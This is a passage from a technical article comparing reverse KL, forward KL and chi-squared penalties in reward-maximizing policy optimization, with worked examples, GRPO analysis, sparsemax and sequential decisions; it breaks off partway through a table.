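The final scores differ greatly only on the third task. On Cheetah, the exact version's advantage was larger with few simulations. These experiments compare an exact and an approximate solution to the same problem, so they are not evidence that forward KL is a better penalty than reverse KL, which Grill and colleagues did not test in the search.

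### Forward KL in language-model training

Some developers may have used a forward KL penalty without meaning to. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Its designers also included a penalty meant to estimate reverse KL, equal to w − log w − 1 for each sampled response, where w = π0/π.

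If the responses come from π, w averages to one, so the average penalty is the reverse KL. But training follows the gradient, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this gradient differs from that of the reverse KL. The training step holds the sampled responses fixed and differentiates only the penalty formula. At the current policy, the derivative with respect to π(a) is 1 − π0(a)/π(a). The derivative of the forward KL is −π0(a)/π(a), and the extra 1 does not affect the optimal policy because it is the same for every option. The policy that training settles on is therefore hyperbolic, with standardized rewards in place of the original ones.

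The standardized rewards depend on the policy, so this is an equation to solve for π rather than an explicit formula. Vojnovic and Yun solve it for questions with two possible answers and fixed rewards. With groups of two, the standardized comparison shows only which answer is better, and the problem is equivalent to a forward KL problem with rewards 1 and 0. If the better answer has base probability p, its final probability is

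π = ½(1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)).

This is at least 1 − β for any positive p, and equals √p when β = 1.

In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards has the same effect as lowering the penalty strength from β to βσ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens further. The better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). With β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, this minimum is 99.8 percent. The result is the same whether the better answer's reward is higher by 1 or by 0.001.

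Their analysis treats each response as a single choice and leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update. It describes the policy that training would converge to, but a real run can reach that policy only if it samples the better answer. In practice, GRPO applies the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word), and Zhang and Ba also find that the token-level estimate has the gradient of forward KL.

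Both papers correct the penalty to reverse KL by multiplying each term by the new probability of the response or token divided by its probability when it was sampled. This ratio equals one at the current policy, so the average penalty does not change, but its gradient becomes that of reverse KL. Zhang and Ba also construct estimates of forward KL with the correct average and gradient. One computes the exact contribution of the k most likely tokens under the base policy and samples from the rest. Their reported gains, such as a rise from 50.8 to 53.9 percent on a set of olympiad problems, come from a method that also replaces the fixed base policy with a moving average, so they do not isolate the effect of the choice of divergence.

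Forward and reverse KL also combine multiple base models differently. Aminian and colleagues penalize a weighted average of the divergences from each base model. Under forward KL, the solution is the hyperbolic policy obtained by replacing the base models with their weighted arithmetic mean. Under reverse KL, the single replacement is proportional to their weighted geometric mean. If one model gives a response probability 0.2 and another gives it zero, the arithmetic mean with equal weights is 0.1, but the geometric mean is zero. The forward KL policy can thus use any response that at least one base model produces, whereas the reverse KL policy is limited to those that all of them produce.

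Aminian and colleagues prove that, with n preference comparisons, the shortfall from the best penalized objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n under forward KL and 1/n under reverse KL. The slower rate may be due to their method of proof, since Wu and colleagues obtain the faster rate for both penalties when the learner collects comparisons as it learns. However, Wu and colleagues' bounds contain a constant that depends on the penalty, the largest value of ψ'(s)/ψ(s). This ratio is always 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL, ψ'(s) = ψ(s)², so the constant is the largest weight that any option could have, which could be very large if the best response is rare under the base policy.

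Wu and colleagues also cite Shan and colleagues (2024), who used forward KL to align diffusion models, which generate outputs by removing noise step by step. They credit the penalty with reducing problems with outputs outside the range of the training data. Forward KL keeps some probability on everything the base model normally produces, but the optimal policy can still put most of its probability on an output that the base model almost never produces.

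## What policy does a chi-squared penalty give?

The scaled chi-squared generator, (u − 1)²/2, has slope u − 1, and the inverse of this slope is 1 + s. The slope at u = 0 is −1, so the weight is zero when s is −1 or lower. The optimal policy is therefore

π(a) = π0(a) [1 + (r(a) − λ)/β]_+,

where the subscript + again means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward, and options with rewards at or below λ − β get no probability.

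If no option is clipped, λ is the average base reward. An option's advantage is its reward minus this average, so its weight is 1 + advantage/β. This holds as long as β is at least the gap between the average base reward and the lowest reward, because a smaller β would make the worst option's weight negative. In the running example, the gap is 0.6. With β = 1, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.6, 0.4 and 2.4, so their weights are 0.4, 1.4 and 3.4, which give the earlier probabilities of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34.

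The bandit formula for this penalty in the preprint by Belousov and Peters has a misplaced bracket. It gives the weight as (1 + advantage)/β, which makes the probabilities sum to 1/β instead of 1. Their later formula for problems with several states has the bracket in the right place.

With the common generator (u − 1)², which is twice the one used here, the weight is 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), so β = 0.5 in that version corresponds to β = 1 here. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use both scalings in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They define the divergence with the factor of 1/2, but the penalty in their first objective is β times the average weight under π, which equals β(1 + 2D), where D is the divergence they defined. They note that the constants make no difference to the optimization, which is true only if β is tuned separately for each version.

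### Rare responses and reward errors

Linear weights limit how much probability a rare response can gain. In the earlier case of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, suppose the response with reward 1 has a base probability of one in a million and β = 0.1. The chi-squared policy multiplies that probability by 11, to 11 in a million, while reverse KL raises it to 2.2 percent and forward KL to 90 percent. The chi-squared limit prevents nearly all the harm if the reward of 1 is an error, but gives up nearly all the gain if the response really is better. β would have to fall to about two millionths for the policy to produce that response half the time.

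There is also a direct link between this divergence and errors in a reward model. Let e(a) be the error on option a, and let ε² be the average of e² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] = E_π0[u|e|] ≤ √(E_π0[u²] ε²) = √((1 + 2D) ε²),

where D is the chi-squared divergence of π from π0. Developers can make ε² small by fitting the reward model to responses from the base policy. The bound then limits the average error under any other policy with a small D. Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences between the rewards of two responses, and argue that KL has no comparable property.

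Suppose again that C's true reward is 0 instead of 3. Then ε² is 0.9, and D is 0.42 for the chi-squared policy with β = 1, so the average error is at most 1.29. The actual average error is 1.02. The policy's average true reward is 0.42, compared with 0.3 for the base policy and 0.238 for the reverse KL policy with the same β.

### Solving for λ when options drop out

When β is too small for the simple formula, we can still find λ exactly. Let P be the total base probability of the options still in use, and m their average reward, weighted by base probability. Setting their new probabilities to sum to one gives

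λ = m − β(1 − P)/P.

The method is then:

1. Sort the options by reward and start with all of them in use.
2. Compute λ from the formula, and then the weight of the lowest-reward option still in use.
3. If that weight is positive, stop. Otherwise, drop the option and return to step 2.

A dropped option never has to be restored. Dropping an option with a negative weight leaves the remaining probabilities summing to more than one, so λ has to rise, and a higher λ would make the weights of the dropped options more negative.

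With β = 0.5 in the running example, the first pass gives λ = 0.6 and a weight of −0.2 for A. After we drop A, P is 0.4 and m is 1.5, so λ = 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75. The weights of B and C are 1.5 and 5.5, and the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.45 and 0.55.

We can also tell whether an option survives without finding λ. Write t for the cutoff λ − β. The weight is then (r − t)_+/β, and since the weights average to one, E_π0[(r − t)_+] = β. The left side falls as t rises, so option a has a reward above the cutoff exactly when

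E_π0[(r − r(a))_+] < β.

An option therefore drops out when the sum of its reward gaps to the higher-reward options, each weighted by that higher option's base probability, is at least β. This sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 for A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for B, so A drops out once β falls to 0.6, and B once β falls to 0.2.

| β | λ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.22 | 1.02 |
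| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24, 0.42, 0.34 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0, 0.45, 0.55 | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 |

B's probability rises at first as the penalty weakens, because B's reward is above average. Once A's probability reaches zero, C's probability can rise only if B's falls.

In *GeMPO*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to samples. They draw a batch of actions from the current policy, sort them by estimated value and count how many get nonzero weight. For α = 1.5, where the weights are squares, they compare squared gaps and find the cutoff with the quadratic formula. Their weights sum to one over the batch instead of averaging to one, so their penalty strength equals β times the number of samples. If that strength is fixed, doubling the batch size halves β. In their robot-control experiments,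 they avoid this problem by automatically adjusting the penalty strength to keep the weights at a chosen distance from uniform.

They also interpret an earlier method, QVPO, as chi-squared regularization with a fixed penalty strength. QVPO weights each action by its advantage if that is positive and by zero otherwise, so its cutoff is the average reward. The equation for the cutoff then gives a β equal to the average of the positive part of the advantage, which is 0.36 in the running example. QVPO's policy is therefore a chi-squared policy, but its β depends on the rewards.

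### The link to sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed sparsemax as a replacement for softmax in neural networks. It takes a list of scores and returns the probability distribution closest to it in ordinary Euclidean distance. As we saw earlier, this is the α = 2 policy with a uniform base. Completing the square in the objective shows why a divergence penalty leads to a nearest-point problem:

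E_π[r] − β D_f(π‖π0) = constant − (β/2) Σ (π(a) − z(a))²/π0(a), where z(a) = π0(a)(1 + r(a)/β).

Each z(a) is the base probability of option a, adjusted for reward, and these values usually don't sum to one. The optimal policy is the distribution with the smallest total squared difference from z, where each squared difference is divided by the option's base probability. If all options have the same base probability, the divisors are equal and the optimal policy is the sparsemax of z.

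For example, suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the base policy and β = 1. The scores z are 1/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Subtracting 4/9 from each makes them sum to one, but leaves A at −1/9. We therefore set A's probability to 0 and subtract 1/2 from the other two scores, which gives B a probability of 1/6 and C a probability of 5/6.

Martins and Astudillo's algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest. It finds the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the top k scores, then subtracts the same amount from each of those k scores. Sorting K scores takes time proportional to K log K, but they also cite algorithms that take time proportional to K.

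With two options, the probability of choosing one, plotted against the difference in their scores, is a logistic curve under softmax and a straight line with flat ends under sparsemax. For the chi-squared penalty, this means that if two options are equally likely under the base policy and their rewards differ by g, the better one has probability 1/2 + g/(4β) until g reaches 2β, and probability 1 after that.

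Martins and Astudillo wanted exact zeros for tasks such as choosing several labels for one item or deciding which words in a sentence a network should attend to. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, sparsemax attention performed about as well as softmax attention while concentrating on fewer words.

### What clipping gains and costs

Clipping lets the policy give zero probability to the worst options without concentrating on the best one. With β = 0.5, the chi-squared policy never produces A, and it produces B 45 percent of the time and C 55 percent. At the same β, the reverse KL policy produces A 1.4 percent of the time, B 5.1 percent and C 93.5 percent, so it concentrates more on C even though it never fully excludes A.

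Clipping caused trouble in the experiments by Belousov and Peters, as we saw earlier, where each new policy became the next base. For example, suppose that by bad luck C's reward is estimated as −1 instead of 3. C then keeps a positive probability only if β exceeds 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. With β = 1, the update drops C and gives A a probability of 0.467 and B a probability of 0.533. If this policy becomes the next base, C has a base probability of zero, so later updates can't bring it back even if its reward estimate is corrected. The average reward can then never exceed 1, which is B's reward.

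Under reverse KL, the same mistake leaves C with 2.5 percent of the probability, and one more update with the correct rewards raises this to 21 percent.

A missing value estimate can cause the same loss as a bad one. When the agent had not tried an action under the current policy, Belousov and Peters found it best to set the action's estimated value to λ. This gives the action a weight of 1, so it keeps its base probability until the agent has evidence about it.

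Clipping also affects gradient-based training. The derivatives that Martins and Astudillo compute for sparsemax extend to any base policy. If we raise the reward of an option in use by a small amount δ, its probability rises by π0(a)(1 − π0(a)/P)δ/β, and the other options in use lose probability in proportion to their base probabilities. For a clipped option, the derivative is zero, so we can't tell from the gradient whether the option is close to the cutoff.

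The usual loss for training on examples, minus the log-probability of the correct answer, also fails because it is infinite if the model gives that answer zero probability. Martins and Astudillo replaced it with a convex loss whose gradient is the predicted distribution minus the correct one, as it is for softmax. A standard language model's softmax output layer gives every response some probability, so the model avoids the infinite loss but can only approximate a clipped policy.

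### Allowing negative weights

Ma and colleagues allow negative probabilities, as in a signed measure, but still require the probabilities to sum to one. For chi-squared, the solution is then the linear formula without clipping, and λ is the average base reward for every β. With β = 0.5, the weights in the running example are −0.2, 1.8 and 5.8, and the "probabilities" of A, B and C are −0.12, 0.54 and 0.58.

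No policy can produce A −12 percent of the time, so the signed measure serves only as a training target. Ma and colleagues use it to train diffusion policies, which choose actions with a diffusion model whose neural network supplies the direction of each denoising step. They draw actions from the policy and multiply each action's training loss by a weight. If no weight is negative, bad actions have little or no influence on training. A negative weight reverses an action's influence, so the network learns to steer away from it.

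Suppose a partly denoised action is equally likely to have started as a good action, in direction +1, or a bad one, in direction −1. If the good action has weight 1.5 and the bad one has weight 0, the network learns to output their weighted average, +1. If the bad action's weight is −0.5 instead, the average is (1.5 + 0.5)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 2, a larger step away from the bad action. But if the weights are 0.5 and −1.5, their total is negative, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the network's output grows in either direction.

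This unbounded case is hard to avoid. When little noise remains, a partly denoised action must have come from an action very close to it, so the total weight is negative near any action with a negative weight. Ma and colleagues therefore raise any weight below a negative floor ℓ to ℓ. In the optimization problem, this amounts to requiring weights of at least ℓ instead of at least 0.

They also prove that the signed target has an average reward at least as high as the current policy's. The difference is the covariance of reward and weight, which cannot be negative when the weight rises with the reward. For unclipped chi-squared weights, the difference is Var(r)/β. But the theorem covers only the target, so the trained network may still do worse than the policy it started from.

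In their experiments, negative weights helped most when the policy needed to explore. One test used a single continuous action, a reward with two peaks and a policy that started at the lower peak. Clipped linear weights always left the policy stuck there, and squared and exponential weights sometimes did. With a floor of −0.3 on the weights, the policy reached the higher peak. Lowering the floor helped up to a point, but lowering it further made training unstable.

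The largest test fine-tuned a generator of DNA sequences to raise predicted gene activity, starting from a score of 0.17.

| Weights | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Exponential (the best earlier method) | 6.52 |
| Linear, clipped at 0 | 6.54 |
| Squared, clipped at 0 | 6.77 |
| Linear, floor of −0.05 | 6.75 |
| Linear, floor of −0.1 | 6.95 |
| Linear, floor of −0.3 | 7.45 |
| Linear, floor of −0.5 | 5.62 |

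The best floor beat the exponential weights by 14 percent, but a slightly lower floor did worse than every other setting, and its scores varied widely between runs. All of these scores are a model's predictions. The penalty limits each update relative to the current policy, so the generator can move far from the original over many updates, and some of the gain may come from errors in the predictions.

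On six simulated robot-control tasks, the choice among non-negative weights made little difference. Squared weights averaged 117.0% of the score of SAC, a standard algorithm, while exponential weights averaged 116.7% and linear weights 113.2%. Negative weights improved scores slightly on two of the tasks. In further tests with different reward functions, linear weights did better when the reward rose steeply near the best actions, and squared weights did better when it was flatter. Ma and colleagues offer this pattern only as a rough guide.

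### Adding reverse KL to chi-squared

Adding a reverse KL term to the chi-squared penalty prevents clipping. Huang and colleagues add this term because their training method, χPO, requires every response to have positive probability. The combined penalty has the generator (u − 1)²/2 + u log u, whose slope is u + log u.

To find the weight, set u + log u equal to s = (r − λ)/β. Exponentiating both sides gives u exp(u) = exp(s). The function that solves this kind of equation is the Lambert W function, defined as the inverse of x exp(x), so the weight is

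u = W(exp((r − λ)/β)).

The slope at u = 1 is 1 instead of 0, so an option keeps its base probability when its reward is λ + β.

We can also write the equation as u = exp(s − u). When s is at most 1, u lies between 0 and 1, so the weight is between exp(s − 1) and exp(s). The weights of poor options therefore shrink exponentially as s falls, as under reverse KL, and never reach zero. When s is large, log u is small compared with u, so the weight is close to s. Huang and colleagues show that the weight lies between s/2 and s whenever s is at least 1.

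The mixed generator has curvature 2 at the base policy, so the table halves the generator to put all three penalties on the same scale. In the table, λ is the reward at which the weight is 1.

| (r − λ)/β | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Mixed, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.00012 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 | 18.1 |

The halved mixed penalty gives poor options even less weight than reverse KL does, because halving the generator halves the KL term and makes the exponential fall twice as fast. For good options, the weight grows almost linearly, nearly twice as fast as under chi-squared. With β = 1, the halved penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.230, 0.367 and 0.403. C's probability is between the 0.34 it gets under chi-squared and the 0.587 it gets under reverse KL.

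Without the halving, the mixed penalty keeps the chi-squared limit on weights. If rewards span a range R, this limit is 1 + R/β. It still holds because log u is positive when the weight u is above 1, so the log term only increases the penalty's slope there.

The KL term can be small. Huang and colleagues' theoretical results hold for a slope of u + γ log u with any 0 < γ ≤ 1, which gives a weight of γW(exp(s/γ)/γ). As γ approaches 0, the policy approaches the clipped linear one, with a smooth bend in place of the corner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the policy gives A 0.6 percent, B 45.5 percent and C 53.9 percent, while pure chi-squared gives 0, 45 and 55 percent. However, a very small γ can leave a wrongly rejected response with so little probability that training never samples it again.

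## How differently do the penalties treat the same rewards?

The table compares the three solutions at β = 1 for responses A, B and C, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average reward | Its own divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.767 | 1.231 |
| Forward KL | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.670 | 2.15 | 0.728 | 1.422 |
| Chi-squared | 0.240 | 0.420 | 0.340 | 1.44 | 0.420 | 1.020 |

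We can't use the objectives in the last column to decide which policy is best, because each one subtracts a different divergence. We can, however, compare how far the policies are from the base policy by measuring all three with the same divergence. In the order of the table, the distances are 0.767, 0.949 and 0.337 in reverse KL, and 1.341, 1.807 and 0.420 in chi-squared. Forward KL gives the same ranking, so the chi-squared policy has moved least and the forward KL policy most under all three divergences.

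The policies therefore differ partly because some move further from the reference policy than others. To isolate the difference in shape, we can choose β separately for each penalty so that every policy has an average reward of 2.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.999 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 |
| Forward KL | 1.195 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.612 |
| Chi-squared | 0.600 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

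Each policy now minimizes its own divergence among all policies that earn an average reward of at least 2. Forward KL penalizes small weights heavily, so its policy keeps more of A and must produce more of C to make up the lost reward. Chi-squared penalizes large weights heavily, so its policy never produces A and produces B as often as possible. Any policy with an average reward of 2 must produce C at least half the time.

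If C's reward of 3 is an error and its true value is 0, these policies have true average rewards of 0.238, 0.163 and 0.5, and only the chi-squared policy exceeds the base policy's 0.3. If instead C's reward is correct and B's true value is 0, the averages are 1.76, 1.84 and 1.5, and the chi-squared policy has the lowest of the three.

### Raising the top reward

Now suppose the reward model overestimates C by much more. The table shows C's probability as its reward rises, with β = 1 and the other rewards unchanged.

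| Reward of C | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.670 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.810 | 0.520 |
| 7 | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.9994 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| 11 | 0.9998 | 0.916 | 1 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.954 | 1 |

The order of the penalties, ranked by how much probability they give C, changes with the reward. At a reward of 3, forward KL gives C the most probability and chi-squared the least. At 10, chi-squared gives C more than forward KL does. At 11, chi-squared gives C all of the probability, which reverse KL never quite does.

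Chi-squared weights grow only linearly with reward, but the policy can still concentrate on C because clipping removes A and B. C has a base probability of 0.1, so a weight of 10 gives it all the probability, and no penalty can give it a larger weight. Under chi-squared, C gains 0.09 of probability for each unit of reward until its reward reaches 7, where A's probability hits zero. After that, C gains 0.075 per unit, all of it from B, whose probability hits zero when C's reward reaches 11.

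Forward KL has the fastest-growing weights, yet it leaves the most probability for A and B when C's reward is high. The shares of A and B shrink only in inverse proportion to the reward gap, so C reaches 99 percent probability only when its reward is about 90, compared with about 7.2 under reverse KL and 10.9 under chi-squared.

Linear weights protect better against an overrated response when its base probability is low. A response with a base probability of one in a million needs a reward about a million times β above its closest rival's to take all the probability, so a single rare response is unlikely to take over. However, a reward model may overrate a whole class of responses, such as those that flatter the user. Responses with equal rewards get equal weights, so the class behaves like one option with their combined base probability. If the base model flatters the user 10 percent of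 the time, the class is in the same position as C.

If C is worth 0 but has a score of 10, the policies for β = 1 have true average rewards of 0.0004 under reverse KL, 0.033 under forward KL and 0.075 under chi-squared. A larger β would reduce the harm, but no β would bring any of these policies up to the base policy's 0.3. C's inflated score raises the base policy's average score to 1.3, and λ is at least that high under all three penalties. B is the only response with any true value, but its score of 1 is below λ, so it loses probability at every β.

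### How sensitive is a weight to its reward?

We can calculate how strongly a weight reacts to a small change in reward. Let s = (r − λ)/β, and hold λ fixed for the moment. We saw earlier that the slope of the weight function is 1/f''(u). Dividing by the weight gives the relative change per unit of s:

ψ'(s)/ψ(s) = 1/(u f''(u)).

In the α-family, the relative change is u^(1−α), which is 1 for reverse KL, 1/u for chi-squared and u for forward KL. Under reverse KL, a given small increase in reward changes every weight by the same percentage. The percentage change is greatest for small weights under chi-squared and for large weights under forward KL.

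An error in one reward also changes λ, and this can reverse the comparison. Wu and colleagues differentiate the normalization equation to find how much. If option a's reward rises slightly, λ rises by a fraction of that amount, equal to

T(a)/Σ T(b), where T(a) = π0(a) ψ'((r(a) − λ)/β)

and the sum runs over all options b. The relative change in a's probability is therefore its value at fixed λ times one minus this fraction. For C in the running example, with β = 1 and a reward of 3, a rise of 0.01 has the following effects:

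| Penalty | Rise in C's probability at fixed λ | Share of the reward rise that λ absorbs | Actual rise in C's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.0% | 59% | 0.41% |
| Forward KL | 6.7% | 97% | 0.18% |
| Chi-squared | 0.29% | 10% | 0.26% |

Forward KL has by far the highest sensitivity at fixed λ but the lowest once λ adjusts. C already has most of the probability under the forward KL policy, so λ changes almost one for one with C's reward. The fixed-λ formula is a good approximation only for options that contribute little to Σ T(b).

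Wu and colleagues report that the constant in their regret bounds, the largest value of ψ'/ψ, is below 1 for two mixed penalties, chi-squared plus reverse KL and forward plus reverse KL. They conclude that these penalties have tighter bounds than reverse KL. Part of this advantage comes from scale. For chi-squared plus reverse KL, the generator u log u + (u − 1)² gives a ratio of 1/(1 + 2u), which is below 1 at every weight. Scaling the generator so that f''(1) = 1 changes the ratio to 3/(1 + 2u), which is above 1 for weights below 1. For forward plus reverse KL, the same scaling changes the ratio from u/(1 + u) to 2u/(1 + u), which is above 1 for weights above 1.

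These results don't cover plain chi-squared, for which the ratio 1/u grows without limit as the weight approaches zero. In absolute terms, the weight changes by at most one per unit of s, but even a small change is large relative to a weight near zero.

### Why the penalties agree when β is large

We saw earlier that a strong penalty keeps every weight near 1, where all the scaled smooth generators are close to the chi-squared one. The next term of the Taylor expansion shows where they begin to differ:

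f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 + k(u − 1)³/6 + …, where k = f'''(1).

The slope is then (u − 1) + k(u − 1)²/2 + …, and setting it equal to s and solving for u gives

u = 1 + s − ks²/2 + …

The divergence affects only the terms after 1 + s. For the α-family, k = α − 2. Write d(a) for the reward of option a minus the average base reward, and Var(r) for the variance of the reward under the base policy. Substituting the approximation for λ at large β that we found earlier gives

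u(a) ≈ 1 + d(a)/β + (2 − α)(d(a)² − Var(r))/(2β²).

To first order, every smooth penalty gives the linear chi-squared policy. The second-order term depends on α. For α below 2, it adds weight to options whose rewards are more than one standard deviation above or below the average, and takes weight from the rest.

The table shows how C's probability varies with β when the rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
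|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1024 | 0.1025 | 0.1024 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.670 | 0.340 |
| 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.896 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | 0.931 | 1 |

The probabilities are within 5 percent of one another at β = 10, but at β = 1 one is nearly twice another. The approximation is accurate for every option only if β is large compared with the largest reward gap. A β that is large compared with the standard deviation may not be enough, because a rare response with an extreme reward barely affects the standard deviation, but its weight can still differ greatly between penalties.

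Belousov and Peters also expect pronounced differences between penalties when the learner only approximates the policy and the value function (its estimate of future reward). The choice of f may therefore still matter in practice, even under a strong penalty.

If the base policy moves after every update, the penalties can lead to similar policies even when the total change is large. Suppose we run n rounds with the same rewards and a penalty strength of β = n, using each round's policy as the next base. The policies from different penalties diverge by order 1/n² in each round, so they differ by order 1/n after n rounds. Reverse KL gives the same final policy for every n, so the other penalties' final policies approach it as n grows. In the example, ten rounds of chi-squared with β = 10 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.181, 0.263 and 0.556. This is much closer to the reverse KL policy for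 β = 1 than the result of a single chi-squared round with β = 1. The choice of f therefore matters most when a policy moves far from a fixed base, as it can in RLHF.

### Changing the penalty reshapes the reward

As we saw earlier, reverse KL reproduces another penalty's optimal policy if we replace each reward r with r' = β log ψ((r − λ)/β), up to a constant. For the two other main penalties, the transformed rewards are

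- chi-squared: r' = β log(1 + (r − λ)/β)
- forward KL: r' = −β log(1 − (r − λ)/β).

The slope of r' with respect to r, at fixed λ, is the sensitivity u^(1−α). The chi-squared transformation therefore stretches reward differences where the weight is below 1 and compresses them where it is above 1. The forward KL transformation does the opposite. Zhang and Ba prove that the forward KL transformation is strictly increasing and strictly convex, so it amplifies high rewards.

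The table shows the gaps between the transformed rewards in the example, with β = 1.

| Rewards | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with C at 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transformed for chi-squared | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Transformed for forward KL | 0.38 | 2.67 |
| Original, with C at 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Transformed for chi-squared | infinite | 3.61 |
| Transformed for forward KL | 0.10 | 4.42 |

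The infinite gap comes from clipping. With C at 10, the chi-squared policy never produces A, and reverse KL can match this only if A's reward is minus infinity. Zhang and Ba's table of transformations omits this case.

The method works between any two penalties. To get from a penalty with generator f to one with generator g, compute the weight under f, then use the reward that produces this weight under g:

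r' = β g'(ψ((r − λ)/β)) + λ'.

Here ψ and λ belong to f, and λ' is the normalizing constant for g. For example, forward KL gives the exponential policy for the three responses if we change the reward gaps from 1 and 2 to 2.16 and 1.09. This transformation is concave and bounded above.

In this sense, changing the penalty amounts to reshaping the reward, and it adds no information about which rewards are wrong. Every transformation in the table preserves the order of the rewards, except that chi-squared treats all clipped options alike. So if the reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, none of these penalties can give the good response a larger weight.

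But we can't choose the transformation in advance, because λ depends on all the rewards for the prompt. In the table, when C's reward rises from 3 to 10, the transformed gap between A and B falls from 0.38 to 0.10 under forward KL and becomes infinite under chi-squared, even though their original rewards stay the same. A developer who wanted to replace a chi-squared penalty with a reshaped reward would have to find λ for each prompt, and find it again whenever β or the reward model changed.

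The equivalence also holds only at the optimum. Under the chi-squared objective with C at 3, always producing A scores −0.33 and always producing C scores −1.5, so A is better. Under reverse KL with the transformed reward, always producing A falls 1.43 short of the optimum and always producing C falls 1.08 short, so C is better. A network that cannot reach the shared optimum may therefore learn a different policy under each objective.

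## Does the formula hold when decisions are made in sequence?

So far, each option has been a complete choice that receives one reward. But a language model writes a response one token at a time, and a robot or game-playing agent makes many moves, each of which affects the situations it meets later. The formula still holds in these settings, but the policy it gives depends on what the penalty compares:

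- A whole-response penalty compares the probabilities of complete responses.
- A per-step penalty compares the probabilities of the next token or action, and adds up the divergences along the way.
- A visit-frequency penalty compares how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

A state is the agent's current situation. For a language model, it is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

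### Whole responses

If each complete response y is an option, nothing in the earlier derivation changes, and π(y) = π0(y) ψ((r(y) − λ)/β). The token probabilities follow by conditioning. Let U(h) be the average weight, under the base policy, of all responses that begin with the tokens h. The probability of the next token t is then

π(t|h) = π0(t|h) U(ht)/U(h),

where ht is h followed by t. A token becomes more likely if the responses it leads to have above-average weights among those still possible.

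### A penalty at every step

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, analyse per-step penalties of any strongly convex form. Let V(s) be the best attainable total of future rewards minus penalties, starting from state s. Future amounts are multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for each step of delay. The long-run value of action a is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')],

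where s' is the next state. In each state, the agent faces the single-decision problem with Q in place of the reward, so

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) ψ((Q(s,a) − λ(s))/β).

Each state has its own normalizing constant. V(s) is the best value of that state's objective, for example β log E_π0[exp(Q/β)] under reverse KL.

Q and V depend on each other, so we solve for them together. We can start with any guess for V, compute Q from it, compute a new V from Q, and repeat. Geist and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the process converges to a unique solution.

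They also limit how much the penalty can reduce total reward. If the weighted penalty in any state is at most M, the optimal policy's total reward is within M/(1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and base probabilities of at least 0.1, the gap is at most 230β for reverse KL and 450β for chi-squared. Forward KL has no maximum, so the bound does not apply to it.

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same form for penalties that depend only on each action's probability, which corresponds to a uniform base policy. They wanted policies that give terrible actions zero probability but keep several good ones. Clipping still requires a finite slope at zero, but it now depends on Q rather than immediate reward alone, so an action with a poor immediate reward can keep a positive probability if it leads to a good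 state.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, each 0 or 1. The base policy makes all four responses equally likely, the reward is the number of ones, and β = 2.

Under a whole-response chi-squared penalty, the average reward under the base policy is 1, so the weights are 0.5 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 1.5 for 11. The four responses have probabilities 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375. The first token is a one with probability 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. The second token is a one with probability 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 after a one, and 0.25/0.375 = 0.667 after a zero.

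Under a per-token penalty, the second token is a separate choice between rewards of 0 and 1, whatever the first token was. The weights are 0.75 and 1.25, so the second token is a one with probability 0.625. The first token doesn't affect what can be gained from the second, so it is also a one with probability 0.625.

| Penalty | Applied to | First token is a one | Second is a one, after a one | Second is a one, after a zero |
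|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | whole response | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Reverse KL | each token | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
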